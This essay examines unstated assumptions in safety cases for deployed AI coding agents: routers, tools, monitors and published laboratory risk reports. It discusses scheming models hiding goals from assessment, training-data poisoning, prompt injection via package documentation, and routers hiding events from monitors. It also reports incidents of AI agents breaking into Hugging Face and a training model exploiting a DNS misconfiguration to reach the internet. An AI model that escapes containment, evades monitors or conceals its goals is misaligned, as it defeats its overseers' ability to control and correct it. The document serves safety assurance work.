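# Assumptions in safety cases for deployed AI agents: the model, the provider path, the tools and the records

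## Safety cases for deployed agents and where their assumptions sit

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write one before a system goes into service, revise it while the system runs, and show it to whoever has to approve the use, such as a regulator, a customer or a manager accountable for accidents. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. Offshore oil, the railways and most recently high-rise housing followed, each after its own disaster. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) connects this history to a change in regulation. Regulators had prescribed how to build and run a plant. Under the newer approach, they set a goal, and the operator, who knows the plant better, has to argue that the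 plant meets it.

Since about 2024, AI developers and researchers have borrowed the safety-case method for large language models, and some laboratories now publish related documents as risk reports. Many of these models run as agents, which means that software runs the model in a loop. The model requests an action, such as a shell command, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model then requests the next action. A safety case for an agent therefore has to cover commands, files and network connections as well as text, and like any argument, it relies on assumptions.

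### Assumptions as part of the argument

A safety case is one kind of assurance case (or assurance argument), a structured argument, with evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. The international standard for assurance cases is ISO/IEC 15026. Under its 2019 definition, reprinted in the *assurance case* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, an assurance case supports a top-level claim and includes "systematic argumentation and its underlying evidence and explicit assumptions". An assumption is a statement that the argument relies on but does not establish. *Argument-based assurance cases*, from the British data protection regulator (ICO), similarly describes assumptions as claims "without further backing" that the author takes to be true.

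ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025) has since replaced the 2019 vocabulary and changed some definitions. The second part of the series, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines an assurance case without the phrase "explicit assumptions" and requires a "convincing and sound argument" from tangible evidence in a given context. "Sound" is used here in its logical sense, meaning that the conclusion follows from the premises and all the premises are true. One false premise therefore makes an argument unsound, however good the rest of it is.

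The 2022 text still includes assumptions, in two places. Assumptions common to a whole field belong to the context, alongside definitions and references, and work like the axioms of a theory. Others belong to individual items of evidence. Each item consists of an artefact (such as a test report), the scope within which it applies, its uncertainty and its assumptions. For an agent, the assumptions attached to evidence probably matter more. For example, a report of safety tests on a model depends on the assumption that the tested model is the one in use, and it is easy to file the report without that assumption.

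### Drawing the argument, and attacking it

Safety cases often present their argument as a diagram as well as in text. The most common notation in high-risk industries is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British professional body, sets out its rules. A rectangle holds a claim, called a goal. A parallelogram holds a strategy, the step that breaks one goal into several. A circle holds a solution, which points to evidence. Arrows with solid heads run down from the top goal through strategies and smaller goals to the solutions. Arrows with hollow heads lead to the side, where a rounded box holds context and an oval marked with the letter A holds an assumption.

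Suppose the goal is "the agent does not destroy the company's code". The strategy might be to argue over each route by which code could disappear, such as a shell command or a forced overwrite of the repository. Each route becomes a smaller goal, with a circle below it that points to test results. A context box identifies the repository the author means. An oval beside the goal about shell commands contains the assumption that the software around the model checks every command before it runs. The diagram includes no argument or evidence for this assumption.

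Whether a statement in a safety case is a claim or an assumption depends on who is making the case. A company that rents a model over the internet can only assume that the provider runs the model it advertises. The provider has access to its own servers, so it could make the same statement a claim and support it with evidence. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a summary of a newer method for assurance cases, treats assumptions as specially marked claims.

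A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the argument. It may count against a claim (a log shows that the agent did delete a branch), against a piece of evidence (the tests ran on an old version), or against a step from one to the other (passing tests on small repositories is weak evidence about large ones). The idea comes from the theory of knowledge. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby starts from the case of a person whose justified belief is true only by luck, because some of the beliefs behind it are false. He therefore counts a justification as good only when nobody can think of new information that would overturn it. Such information is a defeater, and an assurance case should leave none unanswered.

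Somebody has to look for objections to a safety case. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) points out that people judge the evidence, assumptions and reasoning steps, and that they tend to confirm what they already believe. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) diagrams can now include such objections. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) lists dialectic, the notation for challenges to an argument, among the changes.

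If a written assumption looks weak, a reader can search for defeaters to it, ask for evidence, narrow the deployment until the assumption no longer matters, or refuse approval. None of this happens when nobody wrote the assumption down. In the traditional procedure that Bloomfield and colleagues describe, reviewers accept the top claim once the evidence, assumptions and reasoning steps have all passed inspection. They don't inspect a missing assumption, so they end up more confident than they should be.

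An unstated assumption also does more damage over time. ISO/IEC/IEEE asks authors to maintain an assurance case because changes in design, environment or use can affect its assumptions. If the case states that "requests go straight to the provider", an engineer who puts another server in between six months later can find that line and correct it. Without that line, the engineer has nothing to correct, and the case stays on file even though it is now wrong.

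Every argument rests on indefinitely many assumptions, such as that the processor adds correctly, and a safety case that listed them all would be unreadable. Calling the hardest part of the problem an assumption can also be a way to avoid supporting it. A workable rule is to state the assumptions that could plausibly fail in this deployment and whose failure would change the conclusion, and to include a way to check whether each one still holds.

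### The path of one request

Following a single request helps to find those assumptions for an agent. A developer types "fix the failing login test". The instruction goes to the harness, the software around the model that assembles its input, dispatches its actions and applies permissions. The harness adds standing instructions, a list of available tools with descriptions, and any files or earlier messages that seem relevant.

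The agent then sends the whole bundle as a request to a router, also called a proxy or gateway, which passes it to a provider, the organisation that runs the model. Companies use routers to keep their access keys in one place, control spending and switch between providers without changing the agent. The provider converts the request into the form the model takes, and the model generates a reply.

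Often the reply contains a tool call, which is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. Here it might ask for the shell to run the login test. The tool call travels back through the provider and the router to the harness, which checks it against the permission rules, may ask the developer for approval, and runs it. The harness appends the tool's output to the conversation and usually sends the entire history again, because the model keeps no memory between calls. The loop ends when a reply contains no tool call. Fixing one test can easily take dozens of rounds.

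| Hop | What passes | Who can read it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to harness | The instruction | The harness and other software under the user's account | The same |
| Harness to router | Standing instructions, tool descriptions, conversation so far, file contents | The router's operator and anyone who controls its host or code | The same |
| Router to provider | The request as the router forwards it | The provider | The provider, on arrival |
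| Provider to model | The request in the model's own input format | The provider | The provider, which can add instructions, cut text or use another model |
| Model back to harness | Text and tool calls | The provider, then the router's operator | Both |
| Harness to tool | The arguments of the tool call | The harness and the tool's operator | The harness before the call, the tool after it |
| Tool back to harness | Output, file contents, web pages, error messages | The tool's operator and the harness; on the next round, the router's operator and the provider | The tool's operator and whoever wrote the content that the tool fetches |

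Encryption protects each connection on this path separately. The connection from the harness ends at the router, which decrypts the request and opens a new connection to the provider. The router can therefore read all requests and responses in plain text, although an eavesdropper on the network cannot. The harness runs whatever tool call the router passes on.

The last row of the table includes people who have no account anywhere in the system. For example, anyone who writes documentation for a public software package can put text in front of the model if the agent reads that documentation. Prompt injection is an attack in which such text contains instructions and the model follows them.

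### A coding agent and its six assumptions

Suppose a company gives its developers a coding agent. A provider runs the model in the cloud, and the agent reaches it through a router on the company's own server. The agent can use a shell, the company's code repository and a package registry from which it installs other people's software. It can also read and update tickets in an issue tracker through one third-party tool server, which it reaches over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools.

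The company wants to defend the top claim that the coding agent, as configured on a stated date, is acceptably safe for writing and testing changes to the company's software. "Acceptably safe" here means that a named manager has accepted the remaining risk of lost code or data, leaked source or credentials, and malicious code in a release. As evidence, the company has the provider's published safety tests, its own trial of the agent on old tickets, the permission rules in the harness, and logs that an engineer reviews every week. Inferring the top claim from this evidence requires at least six assumptions.

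1. The model acts in use as it did under assessment. Without this, the provider's tests and the company's trial describe the tests and the trial and nothing further.
2. The provider serves the model that the testers assessed. The company sends a model's name and gets text back, and it cannot inspect the server in between.
3. Traffic between the agent and the provider arrives unaltered, and nobody copies it on the way. The company owns the router but probably did not write its code.
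4. The tools do what their descriptions and their code claim. The company can read the code of its own scripts. The MCP server's operator can change both the code and the descriptions overnight.
5. The harness checks every action before it runs, and every action stays inside its intended environment. The permission rules are good evidence only if there is no way around them.
6. The logs record tool inputs and outputs completely and truthfully. The weekly review depends on this directly.

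In a GSN diagram, the ovals for the first two assumptions would sit beside the goals that the test results support, the fifth beside the goal about forbidden commands, and the sixth beside any goal for which the logs are the evidence. The assumptions also depend on one another. An attacker who controls the router breaks the third assumption and can also break the second by sending requests to a cheaper model. If the company takes its logs from the router, the sixth fails too. The six are still worth keeping separate because each needs a different test, and the company can run some of those tests itself but depends on the provider for others.

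### What assurance scholars object to

Only the first of the six is about how the model behaves, while the rest concern the provider, the path and the software around the model. Safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have mostly focused on the model itself. Habli and colleagues, at the University of York, observe that this literature examines a model's dangerous capabilities apart from any particular deployment, whereas earlier work on AI safety cases looked at systems with a specific purpose and setting. They want to combine the two approaches.

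The BIG argument (balanced, integrated and grounded) has four modules. At the top, an ethics argument weighs safety against other principles, such as fairness and human autonomy. Below it, a system safety argument covers hazards in the actual setting and controls such as monitoring and human oversight. That argument in turn rests on arguments about the models inside the system, one for single-purpose models and one for general-purpose models. For the coding agent, the provider is best placed to write the general-purpose model argument. The company has to write the system safety argument, which contains most of the six assumptions.

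One of their examples, a drone, shows how the modules share the burden of proof. A monitor limits what the AI component can send to the propellers, which may reduce what the safety case has to prove about the AI model. The harness's permission rules do the same for the coding agent. But the safety case then depends on the claim that the monitor catches every output, which is the fifth assumption for the agent.

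*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) more bluntly criticises frontier AI safety cases for citing the method's record in aviation, nuclear power and similar fields while leaving out most of what those fields do. If none of the techniques carry over, that record no longer justifies the method. The paper's main criticism is about timing. In established practice, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. Frontier AI safety cases are mostly made after development and rest on evaluators having found nothing wrong with the finished model. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and bird-strike tests are one step among many. The paper also finds faults in how the cases are constructed. In one published template for arguing that a model cannot carry out cyberattacks, a claim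 rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

They ask for risk management in the ordinary engineering sense, with the safety case as its written result. Developers would identify hazards, eliminate those they can, and reduce the likelihood or severity of the rest. A named owner would accept the remaining risk or pay for more work, and a hazard log would track each hazard and the actions taken to address it. They sketch such a case in GSN for two hazards, deceptive alignment (a model that only appears to share its developers' aims) and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each hazard, they divide the controls into those for development, deployment and the period after deployment.

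The criticism of timing seems right, and the sketch is useful as a layout, but it offers little support for the method because it covers two hazards and takes its evidence from existing research. The appeal to established practice is also weaker than it first looks. Habli and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the critique, concede that industries adopted safety cases largely on face validity, without conclusive evidence that they work. They cite the Royal Air Force Nimrod lost over Afghanistan in 2006, after which an official review showed how a safety case can become mere paperwork.

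A company that rents its model cannot do everything Feakins and colleagues recommend, because it has no say in how the provider trained the model. It can still keep a hazard log for its own part of the system. For instance, the entry for leaked credentials would cite the assumption about the router and name the person responsible for it, who would have to reopen the entry whenever the router's software changed.

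## How published safety arguments for agents state their assumptions

The company with the coding agent will want to reuse what its provider has published about the model's safety. How much it can reuse depends on what the published argument assumes, because some assumptions that hold at the laboratory fail at the customer's site.

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) proposed an early framework for how a developer could show that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They sorted the arguments into four categories. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe at all. A control argument is that measures around the system would stop it from causing one. A trustworthiness argument is that the system would behave well even though it could do harm. A deference argument, for much more powerful systems, relies on the judgement of credible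 AI advisers.

Each category needs different assumptions. Suppose the company argues that its agent will not wipe the code repository because the harness blocks the command. That argument depends on how the company installed and configured the harness. If the company instead argues that the model would never choose to wipe the repository, the argument depends on tests of the model's behaviour, and the harness hardly matters. Clymer and colleagues make justifying the assumptions about the deployment a separate step in building the case.

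It is less clear who should carry out that step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) assigns safety cases to the developers of frontier systems, and its definition of "developer" excludes firms that build products on those systems. The coding agent's company is such a firm. It determined most of the deployment setting by choosing the harness, the router and the tool server, and no laboratory can justify assumptions about a setting it has never seen. The documents laboratories published in 2026 mostly keep to the same division.

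### The four claims in Anthropic's reports

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, from February 2026, concerns Claude Opus 4.6, then the company's most capable model. Anthropic uses "sabotage" to mean a model using its access to an organisation's systems, on its own initiative, to tamper with those systems or with decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely, for example by altering the results of safety research. The report's top claim is that the model poses no significant risk of this kind, and Anthropic rates the risk "very low but not negligible".

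Much of the argument is about what the report calls dangerous coherent misaligned goals. A model with such a goal would pursue it across many different situations and would try to keep anyone from discovering it. Anthropic makes four claims:

1. Models that come out of its current standard training are relatively unlikely to have such goals.
2. Its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 found no evidence of them.
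3. Claude Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide them from that assessment.
4. The model's limited ability to reason out of sight and to carry out complex long-term plans makes ambitious harmful actions very difficult while Anthropic's security and monitoring are in place.

A clean assessment is weak evidence by itself, because a model that was good at hiding its goals would also produce one. The claim that the model cannot hide its goals rules out that explanation. The claim about training gives dangerous coherent goals a low starting probability, so the conclusion requires less evidence from the assessment. Anthropic considers none of these three sufficient alone but concludes from all three together that such goals are very unlikely.

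The claim about limited reasoning and planning also supports the adequacy of the safeguards, as does the conclusion about goals. If the model has no hidden goal, it is probably not working systematically against the people who study and monitor it, so the safeguards only have to catch occasional misbehaviour. The overall rating depends on both the conclusion about goals and the case for the safeguards.

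Anthropic is fairly open about the assumptions behind its claim about training. The claim relies on experience with earlier models, above all Claude Opus 4.5. That experience counts only if the earlier model had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and showed no significant warning signs although many people were looking. Anthropic adds that the argument cannot show in advance that all future models will be safe. It also names two ways the argument could fail. Somebody could poison the training data, which might change a model's goals even if the training method stayed the same. A model could also decide to do nothing noticeable for months after release, in which case a clean record would be weak evidence of safety. Anthropic thinks this second case is very unlikely without earlier failures that would have revealed the risk.

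Some of the supporting evidence also rests on assumptions. Anthropic argues that its training tasks are too narrow to reward a model for seeking power, but it has no precise definition of "narrow". It therefore gave the training code to an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, and had it score each task environment for this danger from 0 to 100. Grading failed for a small minority of environments, and none of the rest scored above 18. This result is informative only if the scores are reliable, and an appendix to the report explains why Anthropic trusts automated tools of this kind. Anthropic also cites experiments in which researchers deliberately tried to train misaligned models and found it hard to make the misalignment coherent or subtle. It notes that those experiments mainly used models less capable than Claude Opus 4.6.

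Anthropic acknowledges that its case against misbehaviour that appears only in particular contexts is weaker, because it depends more on which scenarios the testers tried. This is the most relevant admission for the coding agent, because those scenarios presumably did not include a company's own issue tracker, with its odd ticket formats and third-party tool server.

The report's scope also limits its reuse. Anthropic excludes threats in which deliberate harm by humans plays a central part, such as an attacker taking over a router or planting instructions in a package's documentation. The exclusion is reasonable for a report about sabotage by models, but a company deploying an agent therefore cannot cite the report to support its assumptions about the router or the tools. The report examines eight pathways to catastrophe, such as backdoors in code that would help future misaligned models.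 Most involve AI research at Anthropic or other developers, one involves major governments, and none involves an ordinary customer's router or tools.

The claim about limited reasoning and planning is also conditional. It holds "in the presence of" safeguards that include automatic monitoring of how Anthropic's own staff use its coding agent and monitoring of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). The company in the running example has one engineer who reads logs once a week, so it would have to make a new argument, based on its own controls, that ambitious harmful actions are very difficult. Anthropic acknowledges that it knows less about how outside organisations use its models than about its own use.

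Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, repeats the four claims about sabotage, but it covers all of Anthropic's models and adds three other categories of catastrophic risk. Anthropic rates the risk from automated research as very low, the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from novel types as low with substantial uncertainty. The report also has separate alignment assessments for a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that refuses fewer requests and a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 for government use. Anthropic evidently does not assume that results for a model carry over to its variants, and a customer who knows only the name of the model it rents has even less reason to assume this.

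### What METR accepted, disputed and had to trust

METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covers the pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in which Anthropic argued that its conclusion also applied to future models within a specified scope. A customer can use such a scope directly by checking whether a new model falls within it.

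METR reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 twice. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the version of 11 February, and a second review covers a version METR received on 3 March. Anthropic supplied an unredacted text both times. METR accepted that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but saw places where more analysis would help. On the page introducing both reviews, METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to bring the public report into line with the March version, and promised a new review if any later change affected its opinions. A company that cites such a review should therefore state which version METR read.

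METR disputed more in the part of the broader risk report about AI systems automating research, where Anthropic relied partly on survey answers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) cites METR's research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys, meaning answers whose stated confidence matches how often they are right. METR also objected that the argument overlooks an intermediate possibility, in which AI substantially speeds up research before it can fully automate it. This objection is a defeater against a step in the reasoning, because even if every survey answer were accurate, the absence of full automation would not show that the danger is small.

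Anthropic's report and METR's review cover only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR states that neither applies to Claude Mythos Preview, a later and stronger model. If a provider moves the coding agent to a model more capable than Opus 4.6, the company can no longer use either document as evidence from the day of the change.

METR also tested some safeguards directly. One of its staff, David Rein, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing agents (METR, 2026). He found several vulnerabilities that were new to Anthropic, which has since fixed some of them. METR judged that none severely undermined the sabotage report's major claims. Testing of this kind provides better evidence than a reading of documents because an attack can expose an assumption that nobody wrote down, but this test covered only one part of Anthropic's own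 systems.

For much of the rest, METR relied on what Anthropic gave it. A reviewer in that position has to take many of the developer's answers in good faith, and a developer that tried to mislead the reviewer would have a fair chance of succeeding. The review therefore depends on the assumption that the provider is honest, and a customer who relies on the review makes the same assumption.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training and its three stages

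OpenAI published its documents after an incident in July 2026 in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and argues that they cannot yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

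OpenAI's proposal partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that frontier AI safety cases come after development is over, because it calls for the safety argument while training can still be stopped. But it covers only a short part of a model's life. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI says the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning but not to internal or external deployment.

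OpenAI writes the guidelines as measures to take, but readers can infer the assumption behind most of them. Developers should track whether a model recognises that it is in a test and set thresholds that block the run, to protect the assumption that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour elsewhere. They should attack their own sandboxes (enclosed environments that limit what a program can reach) with versions of the model from the current training run, because the containment argument depends on the assumption that this particular model cannot get out. They should keep transcripts of agents' activity in storage where nobody can overwrite them, because anyone investigating later has to assume that the record is intact.

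Safety arguments also depend on people. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, OpenAI wants several senior managers to review the documentation, each with the power to veto the training run. It also wants the run to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. With the automatic pause, the argument no longer has to assume that somebody is always awake to read the alert, and removing an assumption is generally safer than defending it.

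OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, extends the account to deployment. OpenAI divides a model's life into a research stage, an internal stage in which employees use it for practical work, and an external stage in which customers do. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company uses several layers of protection throughout, but the ones it relies on most differ by stage.

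During research, OpenAI cannot yet count on the model's alignment (its disposition to act as its developers intend), so it relies heavily on containment and monitoring. It trains the model without live internet access, inside sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers, and has its strongest models try to break out. Once employees use the model, it may reach the wider internet and the company's chat system, code and infrastructure. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI then depends more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. When customers use the model, alignment and system-level controls also matter more than they did in training.

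The main assumption behind the safety argument changes as the model moves from research to customers. In research, it is mainly that containment works. Once a customer installs the agent, it is to a large extent that the model behaves well, and part of the evidence for that comes from a stage when the model had no live internet access. Internal use is closer to customer use, because employees give the model real work and real access, but it still takes place on OpenAI's own systems.

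OpenAI does not present any layer as reliable by itself. It concluded from the Hugging Face incident that sandboxes alone will not contain highly capable models. IT之家 also reports that on 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration mistake in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days. It has since built a control that can stop further output from research workloads within 35 seconds of a command. The control is in the servers that run the models, so it does not depend on each research project having a working off switch.

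At the external stage, the customer takes over some of the controls. The sandbox for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, limits which files and networks the agent's commands can reach on the user's machine. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* explains that users set these limits. By default, the profile for a code repository lets commands change most files in the repository and read widely elsewhere on the machine, but gives them no network access. OpenAI concedes that commands may therefore be able to read files that contain access keys, and that the network block is what prevents them from uploading those keys directly.

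The coding agent in the running example needs network access to install packages from a registry. With Codex, the company would have to loosen the default network restriction that keeps the keys from leaving, and its safety case would need a new argument about which addresses the agent can reach. OpenAI gives an example of harm that is possible even with the default in place. The agent could alter a locally installed code formatter, which the user's editor might later run outside the sandbox when the user saves a file. OpenAI says training and alignment have to help prevent harm from actions the sandbox permits.

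Outside assessors will examine some of these points. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers by assessing four claims: that training gave no incentive for this, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. The list resembles Anthropic's claims about goals but adds a record of actual use.

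Apollo's terms affect how much a reader can later verify. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns only from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so, which shows the reader where support is missing. thezvi thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive promised in September. The initial assessments cover training and internal use, which limits their value to customers.

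### A customer's case with its doubts left open

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case that starts from the customer's side. The customer is RobotCorp, a fictional firm that makes robots that work alongside people and wants a coding agent to write product code. The case covers one danger, scheming, in which an agent secretly works towards aims of its own. RobotCorp is in a similar position to the company in the running example, except that bad code could injure somebody.

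Barrett and colleagues treat a published argument by Google DeepMind as a possible component safety case, which is an argument about one part of a system that the customer can build into a safety case for the whole. They conclude that customers would benefit from component cases and that frontier developers do not currently provide them. A system card or risk report is a poor substitute because the customer has to extract the conditions under which each claim holds.

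Unlike the other cases, the RobotCorp case marks defeaters as open or unresolved where no good answer exists. It also withdraws a justification it had inherited for human oversight of the code. Several of the defeaters concern the claim that the firm could take the agent out of service if something went wrong. Time passes between detection and response, and the agent may become more capable during the period the claim covers. Faulty code may also already be inside robots that the firm has shipped, and switching off the agent would leave that code in place, as it would with any coding agent.

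Barrett and colleagues also want the decision-maker to record, for each item, how well he or she understands it and whether the decision depends on understanding it. A manager who approves the coding agent need not understand how the provider's interpretability tests work if only their result matters and there is good reason to trust the people who ran them. But the decision does depend on whether the router can rewrite a tool call, so a manager who does not know this should find out, rely on somebody else's judgement for a stated reason, or refuse to decide.

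They add a list of questions for detecting a case that looks consistent only because its author left out the awkward parts. One is whether the case holds together only because the author drew the system boundary too narrowly. A safety case for the coding agent that covers only the model and the harness would fail that test, because the router and the tool server are just outside that boundary.

The evidence for the method is thin. The team tried it on paper, with an invented firm, and has not yet used its tests of understanding on real decision-makers. There is also no agreed format for recording an open defeater. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) say in *Defeater Cards* that authors describe defeaters inconsistently and that reviewers find them hard to assess. They propose a standard card for each defeater, and report that the cards exposed hidden assumptions in two case studies from different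 fields. Listing open defeaters does not make an agent any safer, and a manager in a hurry can sign the list without considering it.

The table compares the documents from the point of view of the coding agent's company. The last column lists what the company would have to demonstrate itself, including anything the publisher could not have known about.

| Document | Top claim | Assumptions stated | Left implicit, or for the customer to show |
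|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, framework | AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe | Those about the deployment, which the developer has to justify in a separate step | Who justifies them when a customer adds the router and the tools |
| Anthropic, sabotage report | Claude Opus 4.6 poses no significant risk of sabotage | The model resembles earlier ones; the tests would reveal hidden goals; Anthropic's safeguards are in place | The provider serves the assessed model; the router passes tool calls on unchanged; third-party tools are honest; the customer's monitoring is adequate |
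| Anthropic, broader risk report | Risk is low or very low in four catastrophic categories | The same for sabotage, with separate assessments for some variants | The same, and which variant the customer receives |
| OpenAI, guidelines of 28 September | A frontier training run may continue | Sandboxes hold, monitors catch misbehaviour, records stay intact | Everything after training, including routers and tools |
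| OpenAI, account of 18 November | The combined protections suffice at each stage for the model's capabilities and access | No single layer is enough; monitors can read the model's reasoning and actions | A router or tool server that the customer adds does not defeat those protections |
| OpenAI, Codex sandbox | Commands stay within the limits that the user sets | The user sets suitable limits; alignment helps with what they permit | Network access for packages does not open a way out for keys; connected third-party tools are safe |
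| Barrett and colleagues, RobotCorp | The coding agent is safe to deploy with respect to scheming | Assumptions and simplifications, alongside defeaters marked as open | Nobody tampers with the router or the tools, since scheming is the only danger considered |

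## What happens to the conclusion when an assumption is false

A safety case proves that, if its assumptions hold, the system is acceptably safe. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) treats the argument as a logical proof of the top claim from evidence and assumptions. If an assumption is false, the proof no longer supports the top claim, although the claim may still be true.

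### A bound on the risk

Let H be the event that the coding agent causes serious harm within a year, and let A be the event that all the assumptions hold for that year. A safety case that ends in a number estimates P(H | A), the probability of harm given that the assumptions hold. The manager who approves the agent needs P(H), the probability of harm. The two are related by a basic rule of probability:

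P(H) = P(H | A) × P(A) + P(H | not A) × P(not A)

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies this rule to scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. In that paper, A is the event that the whole argument is sound, so a bad theory or an arithmetic error also makes A false, but the rule works the same way for assumptions alone.

The company will rarely know P(H | not A), the probability of harm once an assumption has failed. But no probability is greater than 1, so replacing both P(H | not A) and P(A) with 1 can only make the right-hand side larger. This leaves a bound:

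P(H) ≤ P(H | A) + P(not A)

The table works through the bound with illustrative numbers.

| Claimed risk if the assumptions hold | Chance that an assumption fails | Upper bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0101 |
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.01001 |
| 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |

If an assumption has a 1% chance of failing, the bound on risk is about a hundred times the claimed risk. Making the model ten times safer would then hardly change the bound, but making the assumption ten times more reliable would cut it to about a ninth of its value.

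The bound is pessimistic because it treats harm as certain once an assumption fails. If only one failure in twenty leads to harm, the full rule gives a risk of about 0.0006, still six times the claimed figure. Ord and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument is one in a thousand, the overall probability is just over one in a million.

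Safety engineers use a similar formula, which Bloomfield (2024) calls a "chain of confidence". The expected failure rate is the target rate times the confidence that the system meets that target, plus the worst-case rate times the remaining doubt. With a target of 0.0001, 99% confidence and a worst case of certain failure, the expected rate is again roughly 0.0101.

Ord and colleagues argue that doubt about the argument behind a very low risk estimate should raise the estimate, because almost any other value would be higher. They accept that, in general, such doubt could just as well lower an estimate. The correction matters much less when the claimed risk is already large.

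For several assumptions, "not A" means that at least one of them fails. The probability of this is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, because adding them counts any overlap more than once. This is the union bound, and for the coding agent's six assumptions it gives:

P(H) ≤ P(H | A) + P(not A1) + P(not A2) + … + P(not A6)

If each of six assumptions has a 1% chance of failing, and the claimed risk when they all hold is 0.0001, then the overall risk is at most 0.0601 by the union bound. This bound holds whether or not the failures are independent. Knowing that they were independent would lower it only slightly, to 0.0586.

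### When safeguards share a weak point

Independence matters much more when a safety case relies on one safeguard to catch what another misses. Suppose the company runs two monitors, one that checks the agent's commands against a list of rules and one that uses a separate model to read the agent's transcripts. Each misses 10% of the bad events in the traffic it receives. If their misses are independent, 1% of bad events (0.1 × 0.1) get past both monitors.

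Now suppose that both monitors read traffic through the router, and that the router hides 5% of bad events. Both monitors miss all the hidden events and 1% of the other 95%:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

The pair of monitors now misses about 6% of bad events, six times as many as the company expected. A third monitor of the same quality on the same feed would reduce this only to 5.1%, and adding more could not bring it below 5%. Moving one of the two monitors to the machine where the commands run would help more. If every bad event is visible on that machine, the pair would miss about 1.5%.

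If one fault in the router would break three assumptions at once, the chance that at least one fails is smaller than the sum of their individual chances, so the union bound overestimates the risk. But multiplying the miss rates of safeguards that can fail together is dangerous, because it can underestimate the chance that they all miss. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, warn against assuming independence even for components developed separately. They have little doubt that separate development improves reliability, but find it very difficult to say by how much.

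### What a clean test record shows

The evidence for a low risk is often a series of tests in which nothing went wrong. Suppose the agent makes a serious error on each ticket with probability p, independently of the other tickets. The probability of n tickets without a serious error is then (1 − p)^n. This equals 0.05 when p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is very close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the true rate were above roughly 3/n, a run of n tickets without a serious error would happen less than 5% of the time. In this sense, such a run gives 95% confidence that the rate is below roughly 3/n.

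If the company tries the agent on 300 old tickets and finds no serious errors, the upper bound on the rate of serious errors is about 1% per ticket. At that rate, the next 300 tickets would contain three serious errors on average. To support a rate of 0.01% per ticket, the company would need about 30,000 clean tickets.

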